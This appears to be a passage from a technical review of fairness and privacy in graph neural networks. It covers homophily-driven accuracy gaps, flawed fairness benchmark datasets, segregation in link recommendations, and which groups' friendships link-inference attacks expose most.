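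Research on this problem grew out of work on "subgroup generalization", the study of whether a model performs equally well on different kinds of nodes. In 2021, Ma, Deng and Mei grouped test nodes by how far their averaged features were from the training data and found that accuracy fell with distance, according to *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026). In 2023, Loveland, Zhu and colleagues found that models performed worse on nodes with low local homophily in several homophilous graphs.

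Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, compared a graph convolutional network with two networks that make predictions from features alone. One was an ordinary network, and the other had learned to imitate a GNN's predictions, which made it a stronger baseline. In two homophilous graphs, both feature-only networks did better than the graph convolutional network on nodes with local homophily below 0.4, and worse on homophilous nodes. In two heterophilous graphs the pattern was often reversed, so the graph convolutional network tended to do well on the more common kind of node in each graph.

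Mao and colleagues attribute the disparity to differences between test and training nodes in averaged features and local homophily. Averaging separates nodes that have the same label but different neighbourhoods. In a simplified two-class model, it moves them apart by the difference in their local homophily multiplied by the distance between the class means. For the two good payers, this is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. Mao and colleagues also prove that if two nodes have the same averaged features, their class probabilities can differ by at most an amount proportional to the difference in their local homophily. They infer that nodes with very different homophily are likely to belong to different classes, but an upper limit cannot establish this.

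In a homophilous graph, nodes with low local homophily are also rare, so poor performance on them could be due to their low homophily or their rarity. Ness and colleagues tried to separate the two in a preregistered study. They trained six GNNs and an ordinary neural network on two homophilous and three heterophilous datasets, with 30 runs for each combination.

Low local homophily seems to affect performance more than rarity does. On the homophilous datasets, every model did worse on the rare heterophilous nodes than on the test set as a whole, and the ordinary network did best on these nodes. Rare homophilous nodes were not consistently harder in the three heterophilous datasets. Every model did better on them in one dataset, while another showed a small disadvantage and the third showed mixed results, partly because the rare nodes belonged to harder classes. When Ness and colleagues changed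 edges to make nodes more homophilous, performance improved even where homophilous nodes were rare.

The representations of the rare nodes often still contained the information needed to classify them. Ness and colleagues kept the message-passing layers fixed and retrained the later layers with more emphasis on nodes that the model handled badly. In eight of the 17 combinations of model and dataset with significant results, retraining only the last layer achieved more than 70% of the improvement from retraining everything. Retraining all the layers after message passing did so in 13. Performance on other nodes often fell, so a model may make less use of information about rare nodes because this improves its performance on common ones.

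Neither study compared social groups. A model that is less accurate in some neighbourhoods will be less accurate for one group than another if more of that group's members have such neighbourhoods. Suppose a model is right about 90% of people whose friends mostly share their label and 60% of everyone else. If 90% of Catholics but only 60% of Protestants have such friends, the model will be right about 87% of Catholics and 78% of Protestants. If equal shares of Catholics and Protestants had such friends, the model would be equally accurate for both, however segregated the two religions were.

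### A theorem about local homophily and fairness

Loveland and Koutra directly connect local homophily to fairness. In their model, each person has *d* friends and two features. One encodes the label and has average size μₗ, and the other encodes the group and has average size μₛ. The GNN adds a person's features to their friends' features, then multiplies the sum by learned weights.

Of the *n* people in the training data, *k* have label 0 and belong to group 0. All the others have label 1 and belong to group 1. Group and label therefore coincide completely, and the model cannot learn which of the two features it should use. The theorem compares two test subjects, *u* from group 0 and *v* from group 1, who both have label 0. Local homophily is *h* in training and *h* + α for these two people. The difference between their expected scores for the correct label is

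$$E[p_u]-E[p_v]=\frac{\mu_s^2\,k\,\bigl(1+d(2h+2\alpha-1)\bigr)}{n\,\bigl(1+d(2h-1)\bigr)\,(\mu_l^2+\mu_s^2)}$$

The formula doesn't support Loveland and Koutra's claim that the gap grows as α moves away from zero in either direction. With ten friends per person and a homophily of 0.8 in training, the formula gives the following results, where negative values mean that the other group has the advantage.

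| Local homophily in the test | Shift α | Gap relative to no shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +0.20 | 1.57 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.45 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.71 |
| 0.10 | −0.70 | −1.00 |
| 0 | −0.80 | −1.29 |

There is a gap even without a shift, because the model has learned from the training data to treat group as evidence about the label. As local homophily falls, the gap shrinks until it reaches zero at 0.45, where the person and 4.5 similar friends cancel out 5.5 dissimilar ones. Both people's features then add up to zero, so the model treats them alike only because it has no information about either. The gap exceeds its original size only when local homophily is above 0.8 or below 0.1. The change in the gap, rather than the gap itself, grows in proportion to the size of the shift.

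The published version has the same formula and interpretation as the preprint. The preprint's appendix also appears to lose a factor of two, since its intermediate steps lead to a gap twice as large as the printed one. This affects every row equally, so the table stays the same. A more important limitation is that the proof assumes friends share a label exactly when they share a group, so it cannot separate the effect of segregation from that of label homophily. The formula does show that the gap disappears if the features contain no information about the group (μₛ = 0).

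### Tests on real and rewired networks

Loveland and Koutra also introduced three datasets with varied local homophily:

| Dataset | People | Edges | Prediction | Sensitive attribute | Label homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair | 11,758 | 519,000 | banned from a crowdsourcing platform | English or other main language | 58% |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 7,016 | 59,845 | one of five college majors | gender | 39% |
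| Pokec-Fair | 69,949 | 130,000 | one of five fields of work | gender | 38% |

They call the last two heterophilous because fewer than half of the edges join people with the same label. But with five equally common labels, random mixing would give only 20% such edges, so people in these networks may still prefer others like themselves.

For each dataset, they trained seven GNNs, four of them designed for fairness. In one test, training and test nodes had similar local homophily. In the other, most training nodes had common levels of local homophily and most test nodes had rare ones. They subtracted the parity gap of an ordinary neural network from each GNN's gap to remove differences due to the features alone.

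Moving to the test with rare levels raised this relative gap by an average of 8.6 points on Tolokers-Fair and 13.6 on Pokec-Fair, but lowered it by 3.4 on FB-Penn94-Fair. Loveland and Koutra describe the relationship between shift size and unfairness as nearly linear. But there are only three data points, and the line between the smallest and middle shifts is about five times as steep as the line between the middle and largest.

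Their headline result, that fairness worsens by up to 24% on real data, comes from a fairness-adjusted version of GraphSAGE on Pokec-Fair. Its parity gap was 70 points smaller than the ordinary network's in the first test and 46 points smaller in the second. The 24% is therefore a change of 24 percentage points, and the GNN was still much fairer than the ordinary network in the second test. Part of the change could come from a fall in the ordinary network's gap, which they don't report separately. In the test with rare levels, only three of the 14 GNN results on Tolokers-Fair and Pokec-Fair had a larger gap than the ordinary network.

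To control local homophily, Loveland and Koutra built a generator that rewires real networks. Given a target distribution, it calculates how much each node's local homophily has to change, keeping the total change as small as possible. It then replaces edges. For example, a person with ten friends, five of whom share their label, needs three replacements to reach a local homophily of 80%. The generator makes a replacement only if it also brings the other people involved closer to their targets. If replacements aren't enough, it adds edges.

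When the rewired networks were mostly homophilous, testing on rare levels raised the relative parity gap by an average of 8.8 points. The largest increase, 30 points, is the source of the reported figure for semi-synthetic data. In mostly heterophilous networks, the gap fell by an average of 5.4 points. This difference fits Ness and colleagues' finding that low homophily is a bigger problem than rarity. It fits the theorem less well, because the formula implies that moderately lowering homophily in a homophilous network should narrow the gap. The generator uses only labels to choose edges and doesn't hold constant how often people connect within their gender or language group, so these experiments don't test the effect of segregation itself.

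### Fairness datasets with manufactured edges

Much of the evidence on unfair GNNs comes from three graph datasets, German Credit, Recidivism (also called Bail) and Credit Defaulter. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) built these graphs from tables by connecting people whose similarity reached 80% of the maximum in German Credit, 60% in Recidivism and 70% in Credit Defaulter.

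Such edges can look like segregation. Edge counts from Qian and colleagues imply that 80% of the edges in German Credit join people of the same gender, compared with the 57% expected from group sizes alone. This pattern reflects which features were used to calculate similarity and how those features relate to gender. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) nonetheless treats high sensitive homophily in these graphs as a reason to expect message passing to worsen unfairness.

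Qian and colleagues tested whether the edges are of any use. The table shows accuracy and the parity gap in percentage points.

| Dataset | Edges | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, graph convolutional network | Gap, ordinary network | Gap, graph convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | similarity | 71% | 72% | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| Recidivism | similarity | 88% | 84% | 0.8 | 7.4 |
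| Credit Defaulter | similarity | 77% | 74% | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Pokec-z | friendships | 65% | 69% | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Pokec-n | friendships | 67% | 70% | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| NBA | Twitter links | 67% | 72% | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In the similarity graphs, the edges add little or no accuracy but considerably widen the gap. A bank with such data could leave the edges out. The results for Recidivism are also evidence against segregation as the explanation. Only 52% of its edges join people of the same race, compared with 50% expected by chance, but the graph convolutional network still has the larger gap.

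Qian and colleagues conclude that all six datasets lack meaningful information in their edges. This overstates their own results for the three real networks, where edges raise accuracy by three to five points. However, the parity gap rises only slightly on Pokec and falls on NBA.

The results also depend on how they are measured. Jiang and colleagues found a parity gap of 22 points for an ordinary network on NBA, while Qian and colleagues found 4. Part of the difference may come from which stage of training is evaluated, since Qian and colleagues pick the fairest stage among those with nearly the best accuracy. On German Credit, the same fairness method had parity gaps of 2.6, 5.6 and 8.2 points under three selection rules. Dataset descriptions vary too. Jiang and colleagues report a sensitive homophily of 95% and a label homophily of 73% for Pokec-n, while Sasaki reports 59% and 95% for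 a sample with the same name.

As replacements, Qian and colleagues offered two artificial networks, altered versions of the three similarity graphs and two new Twitter networks. They wanted datasets in which edges both improve predictions and amplify bias. For German Credit, they removed 4,000 edges between people with different labels and added 2,500 between people with the same label. Accuracy rose to 82%, but partly because the new edges contain information about the labels being predicted. They designed these networks to make GNNs less fair, so the networks are useful for comparing remedies but not for estimating how often real connections cause unfairness.

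The Twitter networks are better evidence on this point. In the Occupation network, the task is to tell computer scientists from psychologists, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Using the edges raised accuracy from 79% to 82%, but it also widened the parity gap from 21 to 25 points and the equal opportunity gap from 13 to 16. Most of the parity gap was therefore present without the edges. Even with them, the GNN's parity gap was smaller than the difference in the labels, where the share of computer scientists differs between men and women by about 34 points.

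Later work has tended to accept the criticism but keep using the datasets. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024) kept the similarity graphs and added two networks of researchers who write papers together. A research plan, *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), adopts the generator of Qian and colleagues but also proposes using German Credit and Credit Defaulter. Sasaki calls similarity graphs "essentially tabular data" and built the knowledge-graph networks partly for this reason, but also included two similarity graphs in the comparison. *Grad2Fair* (July 2026) still used Recidivism, while noting that its edges come from similar features and lack the rich structure of social networks such as Pokec.

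## Unequal recommendations of new connections

A good loan model can ignore religion if repayments don't depend on it, but a link predictor has to predict friendships. If most friendships join people of the same religion, most correct suggestions will too. A recommender can also exaggerate this pattern, and people who accept its suggestions change the network it learns from next.

### How suggestions come to favour one's own group

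Suppose that everyone's only feature is a unique identifier and one layer of message passing adds up the identifiers of a person's friends. The usual link score then depends only on how many mutual friends two people have. A trained GNN computes something more complicated, but it also tends to give high scores to pairs of people with similar neighbourhoods.

Suppose a network has two groups of 100 people each, and the chance of a friendship is 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them, so 80% of ties stay within a group. Two people from the same group have 0.67 mutual friends on average, and two people from different groups have 0.32. The table shows whom a mutual-friends recommender would suggest to a typical person, excluding existing friends.

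| Mutual friends required | Suggestions per person | Share from own group |
|---|---|---|
| none | 189 | 48% |
| at least 1 | 71 | 62% |
| at least 2 | 17 | 77% |
| at least 3 | 3 | 87% |

Accepted suggestions increase segregation only if they connect members of the same group more often than existing ties do. Only the shortest list does this. If everyone gained three friends from it, the within-group share of ties would rise from 80% to about 81.5%. If the three friends came at random from the list that requires one mutual friend, the share would fall to about 76%.

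The effect on segregation also depends on which suggestions people accept. If they accepted cross-group suggestions a third as often as within-group ones, the list with 62% within-group suggestions would lead to 83% of accepted suggestions being within-group, so even that list would deepen segregation.

### Fairness for pairs

Earlier papers use the term "dyadic fairness" for a parity gap of zero between within-group and cross-group pairs, as *Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement* (2024) notes. The survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) describes it as a relaxed criterion because it doesn't distinguish between types of within-group pairs.

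The standard also ignores rank. Oldenburg and colleagues adapt the parity gap to rankings by comparing the average scores of within-group and cross-group pairs among the top *K* suggestions. But the top suggestions all have high scores. If 95 of the top 100 were within-group and all 100 scored about 0.9, the gap would be close to zero.

Mattos and colleagues propose a measure called NDKL, which keeps all three types of pair separate and takes their positions into account:

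$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k} \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\hat{\pi}_k \,\|\, \pi\right)$$

Here π contains the shares of the three types among the network's existing edges, and π̂ₖ contains their shares among the top *k* suggestions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* is zero when the shares match. The weights are largest at the top of the ranking, and *Z* is their sum.

To test the parity gap, Mattos and colleagues fixed the number of suggestions of each type to minimize the gap, then rearranged their order. This changed NDKL but not the parity gap. They also found that several methods with small parity gaps over-represented one type of pair in their top 100 suggestions.

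NDKL also has a drawback, because it measures fairness against the existing network. In the network of 80 majority and 20 minority members, 18% of edges are mixed, so a recommender with a perfect NDKL would also make 18% of its suggestions mixed. A recommender that suggested every type of pair at the same rate would make 32% of its suggestions mixed, which is the share of mixed pairs among all possible pairs. This second recommender would have a parity gap of zero but a worse NDKL than the first.

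In Pokec-n, 5% of edges are mixed, so a perfect NDKL requires 95% of suggestions to stay within a group. The fairness of this requirement depends on whether the existing pattern deserves to be preserved, which neither measure assesses. Mattos and colleagues label the attribute as gender, but their share of mixed edges matches the one Jiang and colleagues give for region.

### Networks with adjustable segregation

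Real networks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of segregation. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *TopoFair*, and its revised version, *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, therefore generated artificial networks with separate controls for group size and homophily. The generator adds people one at a time. Each newcomer picks contacts among the existing members, with a probability proportional to

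$$\deg(v) + \mathbb{1}(s_v = s_{\text{new}})\,(e^{\beta}-1)$$

where deg(*v*) is the number of ties a member already has. Popular members attract more newcomers, and members of the newcomer's own group get a bonus that grows with β. With β = 3, the bonus is about 19, so a member with five ties has a weight of 24 for newcomers from the same group and 5 for everyone else. For a member with 100 ties, the weights are 119 and 100, so the preference matters much less for very popular people.

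Marey and colleagues fitted versions of the generator to three real networks:

- Opinion imitates 1,222 American political blogs, with political affiliation as the sensitive attribute. The rule applies to every new tie.
- Friendship imitates a network of 1,034 Facebook users, with gender as the attribute. The rule selects only a first contact, and the newcomer then connects mainly with that contact's friends.
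- Collab imitates 860 French researchers who write papers together, also with gender as the attribute. It uses a first contact in the same way.

The fitted networks have assortativity within 0.02 of the real ones. The fitted Friendship network matches less well in density, averaging 33 ties per person instead of 52.

For each use case, Marey and colleagues then varied group size and homophily over a 32-by-32 grid, giving 1,024 networks per random seed. They hid 20% of the edges, trained link predictors on the rest and had each model suggest ten new contacts to every person. The models in *TopoFair* included Node2Vec, which learns representations from random walks, and two methods that factorise a matrix derived from the network. The revised version of the paper added a graph convolutional network. Both versions also tested methods designed for fairness.

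Finally, they predicted each model's fairness scores from structural measures of the network, such as assortativity, neighbourhood diversity and differences in the number of ties. In the revised version, *R*², the share of the variation in fairness scores that the prediction accounts for, was above 0.90, and assortativity alone reached 81 to 97% of that value. The earlier results were less uniform, and the table gives their range across three models without fairness adjustments.

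| *TopoFair* use case | *R*², parity | *R*², equal opportunity | Reached by assortativity alone, parity | Reached by assortativity alone, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 0.89–0.97 | 0.74–0.87 | 43–78% | 51–87% |
| Friendship | 0.84–0.88 | 0.86–0.87 | 4–24% | 4–24% |
| Collab | 0.86–0.89 | 0.88–0.94 | 74–86% | 75–82% |

The versions differ most on Friendship, where assortativity explains almost nothing in the earlier version and nearly everything in the later one. Node2Vec appears in both versions, so the change of models can't be the only reason for the difference. Until someone reproduces the result, the high figure for Friendship deserves less confidence than the figures for the other two networks.

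### How much of the correlation follows from the definitions

The parity gap and assortativity are closely related even before any model is trained. For a large network with two groups of equal size,

$$d_{\text{within}} - d_{\text{between}} = 2\, r\, \bar{d}$$

where *r* is assortativity and *d̄* is the overall density. A model that predicted every link correctly would have exactly this parity gap. At a fixed density, doubling assortativity would double the gap, although the model made no mistakes.

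Everyone in the experiments receives ten suggestions, so the overall rate of suggestions is fixed. Marey and colleagues give no formula for their parity score, but if it is the usual difference in rates, it largely measures how assortative the suggestions are. Its correlation with the network's assortativity would then mainly mean that the models learned the network's structure, as intended.

The design also favours a high *R*² because the networks within a use case differ only in group size, homophily and chance. Any two measures that respond differently to group size and homophily capture almost all the differences between these networks, so a flexible method should predict the fairness scores well. Real networks vary in many more ways, and the same measures might predict their fairness scores much less well.

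The equal opportunity results are more informative because a perfect model has an equal opportunity gap of zero no matter how segregated the network is. If the gap still correlates with assortativity, models miss more of one kind of link in segregated networks.

Recommendations may be unequal because people in the same group are more likely to have mutual friends. In the network with 80% of ties within groups, 14% of pairs from the same group have at least two mutual friends, compared with 4% of pairs from different groups. If the network forms as in the block model, the same percentages apply to hidden friendships, so a recommender that requires at least two mutual friends would find 14% of those within groups and 4% of those across them. It would therefore be less likely to suggest a person's real friend from the other group than one from their own, which is a disadvantage even if one considers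 the existing pattern of ties fair.

### Other differences between networks

In *TopoFair*, Marey and colleagues also tested whether anything besides assortativity matters, by splitting the Friendship networks into high- and low-assortativity halves and comparing networks within each half. Parity scores were 22 to 59% better where the groups' neighbourhoods were more equally diverse, and mostly 48 to 65% worse where information flowed less equally between groups. One entry in the table has the opposite sign, possibly by mistake. Equal opportunity scores changed by at most about 7%.

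The revised version's test, on 256 networks per use case, also showed that other structural differences still matter when assortativity is held constant. These differences had a consistent relationship with statistical parity, but the direction of their relationship with equal opportunity varied.

These tests can't identify which difference is responsible, because once assortativity is fixed, the generator can vary little except the balance between group size and homophily. Diversity, information flow and differences in popularity therefore all change together. The results do show that two networks with the same assortativity can lead to different levels of unfairness, even with models designed to be fair.

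### A bound on the difference between groups

Kose and Shen (2024), in *FairWire*, derived a limit on how far apart a GNN layer can place the average representations of a group and of everyone else. For a group *k*, the distance is at most

$$L\left(c\sqrt{F}\,(a_1+a_2)+2\sqrt{N}\,z\right)$$

$$a_1=\left|\frac{w}{n}-\frac{x}{N-n}\right|,\qquad a_2=\left|\frac{T-w-2x}{N-n}-\frac{x}{n}\right|$$

The network has *N* people, *n* of whom belong to the group. *T* is the expected number of ties in the network and *w* is the number inside the group, with each tie counted twice, once from each end. *x* is the number of ties between the group and everyone else. *L* is a limit on how steeply the non-linear function can rise, and *F* is the length of a representation. *c* is the largest value that enters the aggregation, and *z* is the furthest that anyone's aggregated values lie from the network's average.

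The first structural term, *a*₁, is the difference between members and non-members in their average number of friends inside the group. The second, *a*₂, is the same difference for friends outside it. When the group is the minority in the 80/20 network, minority members have an average of 3.8 minority friends and majority members have 1.0, so *a*₁ is 2.8. Majority members have an average of 7.9 majority friends and minority members have 4.0, so *a*₂ is 3.9. If all kinds of pair are equally likely to be connected, both terms are zero, apart from small corrections because nobody is their own friend.

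Kose and Shen make three assumptions:

1. The values that enter the aggregation are bounded.
2. Everyone is at least as densely connected to their own group as to the rest of the network.
3. The total number of ties is far larger than any one person's number of cross-group ties.

With two groups, the first two assumptions are enough. The proof is also meant to cover more groups, but one step in that case doesn't follow from the third assumption, which is used to justify it. Suppose a member of one small group has close ties to a second small group and almost none to a large third group. Even when all three assumptions hold, that person can be more densely connected to the second group than to everyone outside it, which the proof rules out.

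A further result extends the bound to the parity gap of a link predictor that multiplies representations. The extension weights each group by its share of the population, which is exact only when the groups are the same size. In the 80/20 network, for example, the majority makes up 80% of the people but 94% of the within-group pairs.

The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't establish that segregated networks produce a large gap. It also becomes loose as networks grow, because the last term contains √*N*. For 10,000 people, that term is 200 times *z*, which can easily outweigh the structural terms. The bound is mainly useful for identifying quantities that a fairness method could be designed to reduce.

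### Bias in synthetic networks

An organisation that can't share a real social network for privacy reasons may share an artificial one instead. Graph diffusion models are a common way to generate one. During training, a real network is gradually corrupted, for example by adding and deleting edges at random, and a neural network learns to reverse these changes. To generate a new network, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step.

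Kose and Shen tested whether this makes segregation worse. They generated ten artificial versions of each of four graphs, trained link predictors on the artificial graphs and tested them on real edges. The table compares these predictors with one trained on the real graph and gives gaps in percentage points.

| Graph | Parity gap, real | Parity gap, synthetic | Equal opportunity gap, real | Equal opportunity gap, synthetic |
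|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27.7 | 35.7 | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Citeseer | 29.1 | 37.6 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Amazon Photo | 32.6 | 33.5 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Amazon Computer | 22.9 | 23.6 | 4.6 | 6.2 |

All eight gaps grew, but the parity gaps for the Amazon graphs grew by less than a point, about as much as the gap varied when Kose and Shen trained similar predictors on different random splits of the real Amazon graphs. None of the graphs describes people. Cora and Citeseer are citation networks, and the Amazon graphs connect products that customers often buy together. The "sensitive attribute" is the paper's subject or the product's category, which is a legitimate reason for a connection.

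In a more recent study that includes data about people, *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) say that diffusion models often inherit and even amplify bias. Their results for ordinary diffusion, without their own correction, are mixed. Across several tasks on NBA, German Credit and the two Pokec samples, diffusion reduced the parity or equal opportunity gap in 11 of 16 cases and increased it in five, compared with the corresponding standard model on the original graph.

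The largest increase was on NBA, where the parity gap for one type of node classifier rose from 9.6 to 22.8 points. The gap for the same type of classifier on German Credit fell from 18.8 to 5.9 points. In the link prediction tests on NBA and German Credit, all four gaps fell.

A smaller gap may mean only that the synthetic graph contains less information. Accuracy also fell in several of these comparisons, for example from 72% to 68% for a graph convolutional network on NBA. Wang and colleagues measure segregation directly, by comparing how often within-group and cross-group pairs are connected, but only in the original graphs and those generated by their corrected model. Their study therefore doesn't show whether ordinary diffusion makes social networks more segregated.

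### Feedback from accepted suggestions

Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, studied what happens when a recommender's suggestions become part of the network. They model interactions as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Interactions between a given pair of groups have a baseline rate μ, and each one triggers an average of ρ more. If ρ is below 1, the long-run rate is

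$$\lambda = \frac{\mu}{1-\rho}$$

Suppose the baseline rates are six interactions a day within groups and four across them. If each within-group interaction triggers on average 0.5 more of the same kind, and each cross-group one triggers 0.2 more, the rates become 12 and 5 a day. The within-group share rises from 60% to 71%, although the baseline hasn't changed.

Perez and colleagues treat the baseline as choice homophily and the triggered part as induced homophily. But they estimate the baseline from the average rate of interactions before the recommender starts, so it can include reinforcement that was already under way.

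The simulations begin with a network of three groups, in which people choose among suggested contacts based partly on group. A link predictor then takes over, and in some runs it is retrained halfway through on the network it has helped shape. With a graph convolutional network, retraining raised the within-group share of current interactions from 0.75 to 0.80, and the parity gap from 0.37 to 0.43.

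Perez and colleagues conclude that periodic updates amplify homophily in the absence of fairness constraints, but their other results suggest that this depends on the model. Node2Vec has no fairness constraints, yet its within-group share rose only from 0.63 to 0.65 and its parity gap stayed at 0.20. The within-group share for CrossWalk, a method designed for fairness, rose from 0.73 to 0.81, more than it did for the graph convolutional network.

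The simulations also assume how people respond to suggestions, the most important thing to know about a real platform. Perez and colleagues applied their measure to Twitter interactions around the 2021 German federal election, inferring political groups from hashtags. Reinforcement within groups peaked in July, well before the September vote, but they make no causal claim. Campaign events could produce the same peak without any change in recommendations. Separating the effects of campaign events from those of recommendations would require records of which suggestions people saw and accepted, ideally from an experiment that randomly assigned users to different recommenders.

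## Whose links and training data are easier to expose

Link inference aims to identify friendships that were in a model's training data, whereas a recommender estimates who might become friends. Even a model that predicts loan repayment can reveal friendships in its training data, because message passing makes its outputs for friends more alike.

### How outputs reveal a friendship

In the six-person network, suppose again that Ana, Ben and Cleo have been in their jobs for 2, 4 and 6 years, and Eva, Finn and Dan for 5, 7 and 9. These numbers don't reveal the friendships, since Cleo is one year apart from Eva, a stranger, but three years apart from Dan, a friend.

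After everyone's value is replaced by the average of their own and their friends' values, Cleo and Dan differ by 1.5 years and Cleo and Eva by 1.75. All seven pairs of friends differ by at most 1.5 years and all eight pairs of strangers by at least 1.75, so a single cut-off identifies every friendship.

In larger networks the separation is less clean. Suppose two people each average over *m* values, their own and their friends', and have *c* mutual friends. If the original values are independent, the correlation between the two averages is

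$$\frac{2+c}{m}\ \text{ for friends}, \qquad \frac{c}{m}\ \text{ for strangers}$$

The 2 is there because each friend's average includes both friends' own values. If two friends have four friends each and none in common, the correlation between their averages is 2/5, or 0.40. With 40 friends each, it is only 0.05. A friendship is therefore easier to detect when both people have few other friends.

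Mutual friends strengthen the trace if friends have more of them than strangers do, as is usual in real social networks. For two friends with ten friends each, the correlation is 0.18 with no mutual friends and 0.55 with four.

A trained GNN adds weights and further layers, but its outputs still contain information about links. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studied models that also make predictions for nodes absent from training. An attacker could infer links from these models' outputs even without knowing anything about the graph's structure. Combining the outputs with traditional link prediction worked better than using the traditional methods alone on every dataset.

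### Differences between groups in three social networks

Zhong and colleagues tested whether link inference works better on some groups than on others. Besides their Pokec sample, they used a network of 1,034 Facebook users with 27,380 friendships and one of 10,000 Tagged.com users with 25,302 friendships. The Tagged.com network is called Spammer because the model's task is to identify spammers. On each network, they trained a graph convolutional network and a graph attention network to classify users.

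Zhong and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew a random 20% of the friendships, and tested two attacks on the remaining 80% and an equal number of unconnected pairs. The simpler attack used only the model's outputs, while the other also used people's profiles. Balanced accuracy over all pairs ranged from 0.59 to 0.82.

They then sorted the pairs by the attributes of the two people. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the simpler attack for gender.

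| Network | GNN | Sparsest group | Mixed pairs | Densest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | convolutional | 0.888 (women) | 0.875 | 0.748 (men) |
| Facebook | attention | 0.804 (women) | 0.789 | 0.680 (men) |
| Pokec | convolutional | 0.688 (women) | 0.635 | 0.578 (men) |
| Pokec | attention | 0.714 (women) | 0.711 | 0.618 (men) |
| Spammer | convolutional | 0.786 (men) | 0.613 | 0.561 (women) |
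| Spammer | attention | 0.794 (men) | 0.673 | 0.583 (women) |

On Spammer with the graph convolutional network, the attack correctly classified 78.6% of pairs of men but only 56.1% of pairs of women, which is not much better than chance. (The text attributes these figures to the attack that also uses profiles, but the results table attributes them to the simpler attack.) Using profiles reduced the accuracies to 64.4% for men and 54.1% for women, so the size of the disparity depends on the attack. Spammer's profiles contain only three features, which barely distinguish friends from strangers.

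One might expect a dense, close-knit group to be easier to expose, but the results point the other way. Zhong and colleagues also compared groups by education on Facebook and by marital status on Pokec. The sparsest group had the highest balanced accuracy and the densest the lowest in all 20 combinations of network, attribute, GNN and attack. These combinations involve only five ways of dividing three networks, however, so they provide much less independent evidence than the number suggests. (One passage in the appendix reverses the order of density for education and marital status, apparently by mistake.)

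Friendships between women were easier to infer than friendships between men on Facebook and Pokec, but the reverse was true on Spammer.

In all three networks, the density of mixed pairs lies between the densities of the two same-gender groups. The gender comparisons therefore don't cover segregation in which both groups prefer their own members, because mixed pairs would then be the sparsest. If sparser groups of pairs were also more exposed in that case, friendships across groups would be the most exposed.

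Balanced accuracy also doesn't account for how few friendships there are to find in sparse groups, which makes an attacker's task harder. In Spammer, only about one pair in 2,000 is connected. An attack that correctly classified 78.6% of friends and 78.6% of strangers there would flag so many strangers as friends that only about one flagged pair in 540 would be correct.

If the attack misclassifies friends and strangers at the same rate, a flag multiplies the odds that a pair are friends by about 3.7 for two men and 1.3 for two women. If pairs of women were more than about 2.9 times as densely connected as pairs of men, a flagged pair of women would be more likely to be friends than a flagged pair of men. The attack can therefore detect a larger share of the friendships in a sparse group but be less reliable about each pair it flags there.

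### Density, number of friends and mutual friends

To find out what makes a group vulnerable, Zhong and colleagues drew 1,000 random subgraphs from each network, each with 5% to 20% of its users, and measured how the subgraphs' properties correlated with the attack's success. The table gives the range of correlations across networks, GNNs, attacks and two measures of success.

| Property | Correlation with attack success |
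|---|---|
| Density | −0.57 to −0.77 |
| Average betweenness of edges | −0.51 to −0.69 |
| Similarity of friends' neighbourhoods | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| Group size | −0.09 to 0.08 |
| Assortativity (simpler attack only) | −0.12 to 0.03 |

Most of the density correlations are between −0.6 and −0.7. There is no correlation with group size, unlike in earlier work on data without edges, where small groups were more exposed.

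The weak correlation with assortativity doesn't rule out segregation as a cause, because random samples from one network differ in assortativity largely by chance. A 5% sample of the Pokec users, for example, contains on average only about 20 of the network's 8,203 friendships. Such samples can't show whether a highly segregated network would expose more friendships than a well-mixed one.

Zhong and colleagues' explanation for the effect of density is that people in sparse groups have fewer neighbours, so each neighbour has more influence on the model's output for them. In Spammer's sparsest group, the outputs of friends were clearly more alike than those of strangers, while in the densest group the distributions of similarity for friends and strangers were close together.

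This agrees with the formula above, but members of a denser group do not always have more friends. In the network of 80 majority and 20 minority members, the minority is twice as dense internally, yet its members have fewer friends in total (7.8 against 8.9). The formula gives a correlation of about 0.23 from the friendship itself for two minority members and 0.20 for two majority members. This mechanism therefore makes the minority slightly more exposed, whereas the density pattern would make the majority more exposed.

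One theoretical result supports the general direction. *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* (2024) studied an attack that infers edges from the similarity of nodes' representations. It proved that, in a stochastic block model with independent random features, recovering edges becomes hard when the probability of an edge within a group stays constant as the network grows. Each node's number of neighbors then grows in proportion to the network, so each neighbor's share of an average shrinks towards zero. The result concerns the density of a network as it grows and does not compare sparse and dense groups within one network.

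The correlation with neighbourhood similarity is harder to reconcile with the correlation with density. Zhong and colleagues measure the similarity of two people's neighbourhoods as the number of mutual friends divided by the number of people who are friends with at least one of them. In a block model, doubling all the densities doubles everyone's number of friends but quadruples the number of mutual friends. Dense groups would then have more similar neighbourhoods and should be more exposed, but the density correlation suggests they are less exposed.

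The two findings can both hold if density and similarity don't rise together. If attack success has a correlation of −0.7 with density and 0.65 with similarity, the correlation between density and similarity can be at most about 0.09, so denser samples can't have had much more similar neighbourhoods.

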